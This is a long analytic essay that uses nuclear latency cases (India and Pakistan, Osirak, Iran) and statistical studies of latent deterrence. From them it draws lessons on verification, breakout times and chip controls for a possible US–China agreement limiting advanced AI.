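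Latency also did not stop smaller-scale violence. The fighting in Kashmir continued through the 1990s and has persisted since both countries moved to open arsenals. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, expects nuclear weapons to prevent an all-out war over territory but not terrorist attacks, retaliation or further escalation. In 1992, while the arsenals were still undeclared, Quester called the arrangement "worrisomely peculiar" in *Nuclear Pakistan and Nuclear India*.

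### The agreement not to attack nuclear facilities

In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor in Iraq, and American newspapers soon reported that India had considered doing the same to Pakistan's nuclear plant at Kahuta. Pakistan reportedly warned that it would respond by bombing India's nuclear complex at Trombay, next to Bombay. If that warning protected Kahuta, the deterrent was the threat of a conventional air strike on a nuclear site near a major city, not Pakistan's ability to build a bomb.

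In December 1985 the leaders of India and Pakistan informally agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Their governments signed a formal agreement on 31 December 1988, which took effect in January 1991. It covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories, and stores of radioactive material. The two countries have exchanged lists of their facilities, with latitude and longitude, every January since 1992.

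Exchanging the coordinates of their nuclear plants was less risky for India and Pakistan than it may seem, because the largest plants were already hard to hide and each side could answer an attack on its own plants with an attack on the other's. The agreement made a surprise attack less likely, though it did not make either country's plants harder to destroy. It has no inspectors or penalties and does not limit what happens inside the facilities. Each government reportedly suspected that the other's first list was incomplete.

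### Why both countries tested in 1998

India had always had to consider China as well as Pakistan. It had lost a war to China in 1962, their border was still unsettled, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Carnegie's *Nuclear Relations in South Asia* (2000) recalls that in April 1998 India's defence minister was warning of the menace from China, while Pakistan's foreign minister was just as worried about India. An opinion piece in The Hindu argues that India, unlike Pakistan or Israel, could not have kept a "recessed" deterrent. It also cites China's help for Pakistan, including a weapon design and missiles with a range of 300 km.

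Diplomacy had also made waiting riskier for India. In 1995 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, which made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, and India feared losing the chance to prove that its weapons worked. India had prepared to test in late 1995, but held off after American satellites spotted the work and the United States objected. In March 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party, which had promised to make India an open nuclear power, took office. India tested on 11 and 13 May.

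Pakistan tested on 28 May, 17 days after India's first test, which showed that its capacity was real and that it could use it quickly. It also showed how easily recessed deterrence can break down, since once one country tested, the other had a strong reason to do the same. Neither country had attacked the other or found the other's latent capability too weak to fear. India tested because it wanted status and a stronger answer to China, and Pakistan because it did not want to look weaker than India.

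The 1998 tests don't show that Perkovich's proposal would have failed, because India and Pakistan never agreed to the inspections or limits he wanted. After the tests, both countries still stored warheads apart from their delivery systems. Shahid and Ghoshal both think this gave the two governments time to calm the Kargil conflict of 1999. But both countries had tested bombs by then, so Kargil provides little evidence about whether an untested ability to build one would have been enough. Shahid also cites claims from India's nuclear command that it now keeps some weapons ready for use within minutes or seconds.

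### Osirak and the argument that latency invites attack

The opposing view is that latency makes a state a target. A state close to having a nuclear weapon cannot yet retaliate with one, so an enemy that fears facing a nuclear arsenal later has a reason to strike first. The standard example is Osirak, the French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli aircraft destroyed on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. Bombing it later would have risked spreading radioactive material, which gave Israel a reason to act soon. Iraq had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with and was already at war with Iran.

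Singh's theory relied on India's enemies leaving its capacity alone, but he wrote in 1993 that fear of proliferation had "compelled" Israel to strike. He thought later events tended to confirm Israel's suspicions.

People still disagree about whether the attack worked. Its defenders say it removed Iraq's quickest route to plutonium, and that ten years later Iraq still had no bomb. Critics reply that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt. They also say the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a much larger secret programme. Singh's chapter gives an estimate of about $10 billion for that programme.

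The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, found in 2011 that Israel's attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. By 1991 Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to build a weapon. The attack gained Israel time, but it also increased Iraq's determination and made the work harder to see.

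The 1991 Gulf War showed another limit of bombing. Singh noted that air strikes had destroyed Iraq's known nuclear installations without seriously affecting its hidden programme, which inspectors uncovered only because Iraq had lost the war and had to admit them. States have less reason to attack a latent state if doing so will probably lead to a hidden programme, but Israel still bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran. The Osirak case alone cannot show whether latency provokes more attacks than it prevents. Researchers have tried to answer that question by comparing many countries.

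### Whether a follower's unused compute would deter a leader

None of these authors wrote about AI, so applying their three conditions to it is an inference. The follower in an AI agreement would be like a state with non-weaponised deterrence. It would have chips, models and researchers, but not the forbidden system. It would hope the leader keeps the agreement because breaking it would bring the follower back into the race.

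The follower's knowledge would probably survive a first attack, because the follower could copy its models to many places and its researchers would be spread across many institutions. Its large data centres would be more exposed, since they are as easy to find as a reactor. China's nuclear weapons would make an American air strike on those data centres extremely dangerous, much as the threat to Trombay may have protected Kahuta. The weapons would do less to prevent a cyberattack that the leader could deny, and a leader that had just built a stronger system might be much better at such attacks. The two sides could copy the 1988 agreement by promising not to attack or sabotage each other's data centres, but cyberattacks are harder to trace than air strikes, so the promise would be harder to rely on.

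It would be easier to make sure the leader knew about the follower's capacity, because inspectors could count idle chips and confirm that they worked. The leader would not have to guess from a newspaper interview. But the leader would also learn from the inspections where the chips were.

Speed is the hardest condition to meet. In the earlier example, Party A could break out in 3 months and Party B in 18, and inspectors needed 2 months to discover a violation. Suppose A needs 12 months from the start of its breakout to gain a decisive advantage, as Gan assumes for a leader. B would learn of the violation in month 2 and finish its own breakout in month 20, eight months after A gained its advantage, so A would have little reason to fear B's unused compute.

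More compute could help. If research speed were proportional to chips, doubling B's chips would cut its breakout time to 9 months, and it would finish in month 11. But A would then need protection against a breakout by B. Since A needs 2 months to discover a violation and 4 to respond, B's breakout time must stay above 6 months. The two requirements together are

6 months < B's breakout time < 10 months.

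B's reserve of compute would have to be large enough to deter A but too small to let B win by cheating first. If A needed only 7 months to gain a decisive advantage, B would have to be able to catch up within 5 months of discovery, but A would be safe only if B needed at least 6. No reserve could then satisfy both sides. With these detection and response times, recessed deterrence is possible only if A needs more than 8 months to gain a decisive advantage.

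Staff are also a less dependable reserve than chips. Researchers who spend years away from the most advanced work may change jobs or fall behind, and a leader could reasonably doubt that the follower would get its old team back. India and Pakistan kept their nuclear scientists at work throughout the period before 1998. An AI follower could do the same by giving its researchers permitted projects, but some of that work would probably shorten its breakout time.

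Even a follower that caught up in time might not be able to punish the leader. A few nuclear weapons can destroy cities no matter how many the other side has, which is why Sundarji thought India did not need to match China. A second advanced AI system, built months after the first, might not be able to do comparable damage to a leader that had used those months to protect itself. The follower's main threat would be to end the pause and restart the race. That could deter a leader that feared the results of uncontrolled AI development, but a leader that expected to win quickly would have much less to lose.

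## The view that nuclear precedents do not carry over to AI

Tolerance, minimum breakout times, shared plants and latent deterrence all require outsiders to know roughly what each party has. Inspectors can establish this fairly well for plutonium and centrifuges. Sceptics of the nuclear analogy doubt that inspectors could do the same for AI on terms governments would accept, and some think the attempt would mainly help China.

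### Why inspection might reveal too much

The American political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make the most developed version of this argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask why governments have managed to control some military technologies and not others, when nearly all have civilian uses.

Their answer depends on two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It is low when the two look alike, develop along the same path, operate in similar places, or allow quick conversion from one to the other. The lower it is, the more closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The higher it is, the more inspectors learn about things the agreement does not cover. For example, someone checking a civilian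 factory for armed drones would also learn how many drones the country could build in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed position over time, and compared the scores with the history of arms control.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
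| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006: no agreements |

An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel looks much like one that makes bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which it is. But they learn little there about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets. They raised no wider security objection, and they recognised that inspections would reassure Moscow.

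Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control when a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Three rounds of American–Soviet talks on limiting such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American space systems.

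Vaynman and Volpe apply the theory to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They argue that inspectors verifying limits on an AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. A rival could use this information to copy the model or find weaknesses in weapons that depend on it. They therefore call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" "fundamentally flawed".

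They propose instead a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by requiring special hardware for it. But they think this could work only if no state could keep a secret lead for long or gain a massive advantage by being first. Unequal AI breakout times matter most when those conditions don't hold, so the cartel would not replace an agreement designed for that situation.

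### What the theory leaves open

An agreement can avoid part of this problem by applying the same rules to a model whatever its purpose. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, any training run above the cap would be a violation, whether military or civilian. But inspectors would have to enter data centres that might also serve an intelligence agency or hold a company's trade secrets, so the risk of disclosure would remain.

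The scope of the agreement also matters. AI is used everywhere, but only a small number of very large data centres can carry out the biggest training runs. An agreement could require these runs to take place in buildings that do no other work, which would make the sites more like nuclear plants. Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets in a similar way. In 1964 an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles were in hardened silos, which set them apart from space rockets. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed their first limits on long-range missiles. They had built the silos to protect the missiles, but an AI agreement could create the separation on purpose. This would be expensive, since companies could no longer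 move chips freely between training and serving customers, and it would not help find undeclared sites.

The historical record also supports the theory less firmly than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores. Both have few military uses, which are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are common in civilian industry. Yet the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological weapons treaty has none, and they place chemical technology with nuclear technology and biotechnology in the dead zone. The scores alone therefore can't show whether AI would resemble chemical technology or biotechnology.

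Their data also exclude technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and they put AI in this group in their 2025 chapter. They acknowledge that governments had little to gain from limiting such technologies. Governments that feared losing control of advanced AI would have much more to gain from limiting it.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies instead of waiting for futuristic verification technology. This would make violations easier to detect, but it would require the exposure that Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse. Governments might accept that exposure if each feared the other's AI more than its spying. Vaynman and Volpe may be right that this is not the case today, but a serious accident could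 change that political judgement.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

The sceptics' case would be weaker if monitoring could verify more while revealing less. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that technical progress could instead make agreement harder.

He starts with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt and how much spying a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical measurement. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

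Daley imagines an AI agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Data centres would produce tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. AI systems could search these records for signs of a hidden run, but they could also work out how often a laboratory ran experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. Future systems might extract still more from stored data. The inspected party would therefore want to provide less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more access.

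Suppose Party B needs at least 10 readings a month from Party A's data centres to be confident of catching a violation, and A will provide up to 12. They can agree on any number from 10 to 12. Better software then reduces B's need to 7, but it also reveals so much from each reading that A will provide only 5, so they can no longer agree. If A were still willing to provide 8, a deal would remain possible. Daley's argument therefore shows that better monitoring can prevent agreement, but not that it usually will.

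Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring system to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and letting the inspected party check what the system collected. Researchers have reduced leaks of such secrets in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley also wants the two sides to test methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

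The agreement that Daley imagines would give warning without capping anyone's AI, so the leader would give up less than under a pause. In the earlier example, A could break out in 3 months, and B needed 4 months to respond once it knew. If A had to declare a run 2 months before starting it, B would have 5 months, enough to respond in time. If A hid the run, B's response would still come 3 months too late. Daley points out that finding a run after the model has been trained and copied provides no warning.

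He also acknowledges that a leader expecting a lasting, decisive advantage would have no incentive to join. A warning agreement is therefore hardest to reach when the follower most needs it. It is easiest to reach when both sides think a temporary lead matters little.

### Whether limits on AI would favour China

Other sceptics would reject an agreement even if inspections revealed no secrets. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, call it a "category error" to count and cap AI as if it were a class of weapons. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. In their view, countries are really competing over chips, factories, engineers and electricity. According to the article, Claude, Anthropic's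 AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on ideas from a conversation with one of the authors.

Dodge and Hochberg also think an agreement would favour China because slowing everyone would give China time to catch up, especially if it cheated. They expect American law to hold American companies to a treaty while Communist Party officials let Chinese companies ignore it, and they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud services and skilled people. They think strict controls could preserve the West's supply advantages for close to ten years.

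The worry about China catching up is strongest for an agreement that restrained only the United States, or that let China expand its chip industry during a pause. If both parties really stopped, the gap between their models would stay roughly the same. The United States would also keep its shorter breakout time, so it would be better placed than China if the agreement collapsed. China would benefit from not falling further behind, but the United States would not necessarily lose if continuing the race was dangerous for both.

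Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also requires much of the tracking they think an agreement could not achieve. They want controls on all advanced chips, including those already sold. Their own evidence shows how difficult this is. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If the United States learned to track chips well enough to deny them to China, an agreement could use some of the same methods. Export controls do have the advantage of not needing China's consent.

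The article also blames Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to share civil nuclear technology, for helping some countries towards weapons, while *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace* credits it with laying the groundwork for today's nuclear institutions. The two assessments are compatible. India's use of a civil reactor for its 1974 nuclear test is a good reason to be cautious about sharing advanced AI to secure an agreement, but not an argument against limiting chips.

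### The physical differences between uranium and AI

AI models, unlike enriched uranium, can speed up the rest of the work, which makes progress hard to judge. Suppose an AI project has four equal stages and its research speed doubles after each one. If the first stage takes 6 months, the others take 3, 1.5 and 0.75, for a total of 11.25. Governments that need 4 months to respond would have to begin by month 7.25, when the project is 35 per cent complete and still looks far from finished. An enrichment plant working at a steady rate over the same 11.25 months would be 64 per cent of the way to its target by then.

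The doubling is a hypothetical figure, but any acceleration has this effect. The timing test can still account for acceleration because it uses months, not the share of work completed. Acceleration mainly makes the number of months harder to estimate, and catch-up times may also fall during a pause. Limits on chips would slow this process somewhat, since AI systems need computing power both to run and to test new ideas.

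Models are also easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A party that deletes a model can keep a copy, and no inspector can prove that it has not. When Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, by contrast, inspectors could confirm that the material was gone. An agreement that relied on destroying models would be much less secure than one that relied on removing uranium.

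Nuclear agreements faced a similar problem after Khan's network sold centrifuge designs. Governments could not recover the knowledge, so they concentrated on controlling materials and equipment. The equivalent for AI would be to control chips, since a copied model needs many of them for large-scale research. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage thinks the chip supply chain is easier to monitor than nuclear supply chains. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while the most advanced chips come mainly from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

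Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no input as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed. The concentration of chip supply is therefore a good basis for an agreement that starts soon, but not for one meant to last decades without revision.

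No agreed quantity marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn note that even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A cap on training can serve as a rough threshold, but Daley points out that reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computing power when they answer questions.

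The "significant quantity" of nuclear material is also a convention, so negotiators do not need a perfect threshold for AI. But an AI threshold would need far more frequent revision, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls each year as algorithms improve, while the amount of uranium needed for a weapon stays about the same.

If the value of AI rises gradually, an agreement could limit the pace of development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Under such an agreement, a small violation might bring only a small gain, so discovering it late would matter less. Horowitz and Kahn concede, however, that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage. Near that point, a small violation might bring a larger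 gain.

The last difference is that the United States and China already have nuclear weapons, so an air strike could not be the last resort for enforcing an agreement, as it was against Iran. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that both nuclear arsenals may discourage large attacks on AI facilities but would do less to prevent small or deniable ones. In the same collection, James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, the party that lost an AI race could still deter an invasion, and both parties could accept more uncertainty in an agreement. But, as Mueller points out, leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might still attack first.

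Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, such as START, may therefore be better models for enforcement than the JCPOA. Both countries accepted inspections even though neither could safely force the other to comply. But their nuclear forces were roughly equal, whereas the JCPOA limited a much weaker country. An AI agreement would face the problems of both, since its main parties would be nuclear-armed and unequal in the AI capabilities it limited.

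### When people believe the inspectors and war comes anyway

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote his essay in June 2025, during the attacks on Iran. He supports an "IAEA for AI" with access to the largest data centres and a staff that all sides trust. He thinks the nuclear IAEA largely had access and credibility in Iran. Hardly anyone disputed its main findings, but as he wrote, "bombs are still falling".

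Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects a similar one with AI. Inspectors could probably monitor the ten largest data centres, but the next hundred or thousand would be much harder. They might also miss a company disabling a safety feature because it slowed an effort to automate AI research.

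This is a serious objection to relying on inspection alone, but the war does not show that inspection combined with agreed limits must fail. By 2025 the United States had left the JCPOA and Iran had far exceeded the deal's limits. Brundage himself thinks it plausible that the deal would have prevented the crisis if it had survived. Even when inspectors can report how much uranium a country has, governments have to agree how much is too much and what they will do if a country exceeds that amount.

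Brundage also warns that some important AI breakouts might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he says the most dangerous activities may take months. A very large training run can take months, so it would normally leave more time. The fastest breakouts would more likely come from a party that already had the necessary model and chips and only had to use them differently, for example by setting the model to work on improving itself.

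No committee could respond to that within hours, so an agreement would have to prohibit the dangerous combination of model and chips in advance or include a way to shut the chips down automatically. Brundage hopes trustworthy AI auditors could monitor compliance but does not claim to know whether this is feasible.

### Which lessons would survive

If the sceptics are right that neither the United States nor China would give inspectors enough access to verify a cap on AI, Japan is a poor model, because its neighbours can at least check its declarations. A minimum breakout time like the JCPOA's would not be feasible either, since it depended on counting centrifuges and weighing uranium. A jointly run data centre would also not be feasible if either party feared it would expose its secrets.

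The timing test would still apply, because it does not depend on the properties of uranium. If better inspection were politically impossible, governments could use their own intelligence services to look for violations and try to respond faster, for instance by agreeing on sanctions in advance. The Iranian case also supports preparing responses in advance, since accurate findings did little to settle what other governments should do.

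Governments could also make rules about actions they can observe, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest for technologies in the dead zone. India and Pakistan made such a rule when they promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. But other governments may learn of a violation only after the damage is done, so such rules would be little help against a breakout that gave the violator a decisive advantage.

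Chip export controls would also remain possible, because Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States can apply them without inspecting Chinese laboratories. These controls would lengthen the follower's breakout time but do little to lengthen the leader's. Advance notice of large training runs could help the follower more, if the two sides could verify it without exposing too much. But a leader that expected a decisive advantage would have the strongest reason to refuse.

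## Whether being close to a weapon deters or provokes: the statistical evidence

Political scientists have compared dozens of countries over half a century to find out whether latency deters attacks or provokes them. They disagree, partly because they measure latency differently and partly because its effects are hard to separate from those of the dangers that lead states to seek it.

### How researchers turned latency into data

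The early measures of nuclear latency were checklists of resources. In 1984 the American political scientist Stephen Meyer listed ten things a weapons programme needs, including uranium deposits, steel, electricity, nitric acid and nuclear engineers. By his count, 34 countries could build a weapon. Richard Stoll later updated the data and dropped the requirement for domestic uranium, which raised the total to the high 40s. In 2007 Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke kept seven of Meyer's ten items and scored each country from 0 to 7 for each year.

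None of these checklists recorded whether a country had a plant that could make weapons material. They used substitutes, such as whether it had run a research reactor for at least three years. As a result, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the maximum score on Jo and Gartzke's scale in 2001. Japan could not score higher than these four countries, even though none of them had a nuclear power station or an enrichment plant. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, complained that even the most sophisticated studies too often used misleading measures. He also thought that journalists and diplomats had misread IAEA reports and so exaggerated how many states could build a weapon quickly.

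In 2015 Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset of individual enrichment and reprocessing plants. They searched the 69 countries that had ever run a research reactor for every such plant on which construction had started between 1939 and 2012. They required two independent sources to include a plant, and five to conclude that a country had never tried to build one. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. For each plant they recorded its dates, method and size, whether it was secret at first, whether it had a military purpose, whether it was under safeguards, and whether foreign governments had helped to build it or shared its ownership. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, a public version of the data, lists 253 plants.

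In their own analysis, Fuhrmann and Tkach counted any unarmed state with at least one operating plant as latent. This puts Japan in the same category as Yugoslavia, whose plants could separate only laboratory amounts of plutonium. Researchers who find this too broad can count the plants instead, or include only commercial ones. But the dataset doesn't record stocks of nuclear material. If Japan closed its last plant, it would no longer count as latent, even with almost ten tonnes of separated plutonium in storage. In 2010, Paul Nelson and Christopher Sprecher counted only unarmed states with large-scale plants and found five: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands.

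Bradley Smith and William Spaniel assume that nobody can observe nuclear proficiency directly. They estimate it from many indicators at once, including industrial resources and sensitive plants. In a simple model of this kind, the probability that a country with proficiency *θ* has a given indicator is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*θ* − *d*))).

Here *d* is the proficiency at which a country has an even chance of having the indicator, and *b* is how sharply the indicator separates advanced countries from the rest. Suppose a large electricity industry has *d* = −1 and *b* = 1, while an enrichment plant has *d* = 2 and *b* = 2. A country with a proficiency of 1 would have an 88 per cent chance of having the electricity industry and a 12 per cent chance of having the plant. Finding an enrichment plant should therefore raise the estimate of a country's proficiency much more than finding power stations.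 Each estimate also has a range of error, which the checklists lack. But the scale has no natural units, so a score cannot be converted into months from a weapon.

| Measure | What it records | States counted | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer | Ten resources, by country and year | 34 | Included |
| Jo and Gartzke | Seven resources, by country and year | Scored from 0 to 7 | No higher than Colombia |
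| Nelson and Sprecher | Large plants, by country at one date | 5 | Included |
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Individual plants, 1939–2012 | 31, including ten that later armed | Included, on a par with Yugoslavia |
| Smith and Spaniel | Estimated proficiency, by country and year | Scored on a continuous scale | High, with a range of error |

### Disputes, sanctions and attacks

Fuhrmann and Tkach tested their measure on military disputes from 1945 to 2000. For each pair of states in each year, they recorded whether either state threatened, displayed or used force against the other, treating each direction separately. With other factors held at their average values, a latent target was nearly 40 per cent less likely to face a dispute, and this result held when they accounted separately for active weapons programmes. Latent states also seemed 77 per cent more likely to start disputes, but that result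 disappeared once the analysis included weapons programmes. They called their findings "far from definitive".

These percentages apply to very small probabilities. *When personalism matters* (2024), which reuses much of the same data, estimates that latency raises the chance of one state starting a dispute with another in a given year from about 1.5 in 10,000 to 2.1 in 10,000. A state with 150 possible targets would therefore start a dispute about every 32 years instead of every 44. These figures are averages across pairs of states, most of which have no reason to fight, so the chance would be much higher between hostile neighbours.

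The same article finds that personalist dictatorships, in which the leader faces no effective check, account for much of this increase. The effect of latency is statistically significant only above about 0.66 on a 0-to-1 index of personalism, and even then only by a lenient standard. The article also finds, as Fuhrmann and Tkach did, that states are less likely to start disputes with targets that have nuclear latency.

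Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no less likely than others to be the targets of violent disputes. They started more disputes and were more likely to face American sanctions. They were also no better at getting their way through threats, although Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a moderate amount of latency can win concessions from Washington.

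Benjamin Jones, Eleonora Mattiacci and Timothy Nordstrom later compared countries year by year from 1939 to 2004. They also found that latent states started more disputes, whether their leaders were hawks or doves, and that latency had no significant effect on how often other states targeted them.

The evidence that latent states start more disputes is somewhat stronger than the evidence that latency protects them. The two analyses that found a protective effect used largely the same data and compared pairs of states in the same way, so the second adds less support than a fully independent study would.

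Attacks on nuclear sites are much rarer than military disputes in general. In 2010 Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied both these attacks and cases in which governments had seriously considered attacking. They found that attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies were far apart. These findings suggest that who has the capability matters a great deal, as well as how advanced it is, which fits the contrast between Japan and Iran.

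### Restraint and racing

In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) argues that latency can deter or provoke, depending on whether other governments think the state is racing for a bomb. A restrained state can make weapons material but persuades others that it will stay unarmed unless threatened. An unrestrained state has already decided to arm, as Iraq had in the 1980s.

Fuhrmann tested this on pairs of rivals between 1946 and 2010, using UN votes to measure how closely their foreign policies agreed. When one rival gained an enrichment or reprocessing plant, he compared the change in their agreement afterwards with the change in similar pairs. For example, if agreement rose by 10 points in the first group and by 4 in the second, the estimated effect would be 6 points. This method removes the influence of anything constant within a pair, such as geography, but not of events at about the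 same time as the new plant.

Agreement in United Nations votes improved by 8 to 12 per cent for at least the first six years when the latent state was restrained, but worsened by 10 to 32 per cent when it was racing for a bomb. These votes are very different from decisions about war, but Fuhrmann also looked at fatal disputes, international crises and American troop deployments. Restrained latent states had fewer crises, and those allied with the United States eventually got more American troops. Their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Unrestrained states faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), which summarises a later talk by Fuhrmann, lists entrenched opposition from other states as another disadvantage of actively pursuing a weapon.

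This could explain why Japan and Iraq had such different experiences. However, restraint may result from good relations as well as cause them. A government that gets on better with its rival has less reason to race for a bomb, and the two would probably vote together more often even if neither had built a plant.

Iran also shows how hard it is to apply the theory in advance. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the book's first chapter, argues that an operating enrichment industry should discourage attack because the sites are usually spread out, the country's scientists can rebuild them, and bombing them might release radioactive material. The chapter mentions Iran's Fordow plant, 300 feet below a mountain, as an example of protection, but the United States bombed it about eight months after the book came out.

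The chapter acknowledged that a country with a strong military might succeed in such an attack, and one case cannot refute a claim about averages. It also isn't clear how to classify Iran, because the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. The attack is evidence against the theory if Iran was restrained, but evidence for it if Iran was racing. Researchers therefore have to classify a state's intentions before they know whether anyone attacked it.

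Restraint may also be hard to communicate. One statistical analysis found that other states were significantly more likely to target nuclear-capable states led by former rebels than those led by others. Costly signals did not seem to affect whether other governments believed a programme was for weapons or energy. If that is right, a government may have little control over how others see its latency.

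### Why the results conflict

The datasets contain fewer independent cases than rows. If Japan faces 150 possible attackers a year for 30 years, it contributes 4,500 rows, but it became latent only once. Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for the same pair of states appearing year after year, but not for Japan's latency being the same fact in all 150 pairs. This omission probably made their result look more certain than it was. Jones and his colleagues grouped their data by country and found no protective effect, which fits this explanation, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

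Threatened states also have more reason to seek latency, which can make latency look dangerous even when it helps. Suppose ten threatened states each have a 20 per cent chance of a dispute in a given year, ten safe states each have a 5 per cent chance, and latency cuts any state's risk by a quarter. If eight of the threatened states and two of the safe ones become latent, the average risk is 12.75 per cent for the latent states and 8 per cent for the others. Latency seems to raise the risk by more than half, although it lowered the risk of every state that had it.

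The type of government can have a similar effect. *When personalism matters* finds that personalist regimes are almost twice as likely as others to pursue latency, and earlier research found that they start more conflicts in general. Some of the aggression that researchers attribute to latency may therefore come from the leaders who pursue latency. Fuhrmann also examined why states had sought latency in 22 cases, which helps separate threatened states from those that mainly wanted fuel.

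Alliances can bias the results in the other direction. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are all latent and have American protection, so attackers may avoid them because of the United States and not because of their plants. Many studies control for whether the two states in a pair are allied with each other. For China and Japan, that variable doesn't capture Japan's alliance with the United States, which matters most. *When personalism matters* partly addresses this by including a measure of how closely each state's alliances resemble those of the United States.

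A better measure of American protection would not fully solve the problem. Fuhrmann found that latency eventually brings American allies more American troops. If latency caused those deployments, they are part of how it protects a state, and controlling for them would remove part of latency's effect from the estimate. But if the United States would have sent the troops anyway, leaving them out would attribute the alliance's protection to latency.

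The measures also count many plants that rivals may have ignored. About 40 per cent of the plants in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data are laboratory facilities, and a state may build even a large plant just to secure its fuel. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that countries are considering enriching their own uranium because Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and they fear disruptions to supply. If rivals ignore some of these plants, counting all of them will tend to make any effect of latency look smaller, which may partly explain some findings of no effect.

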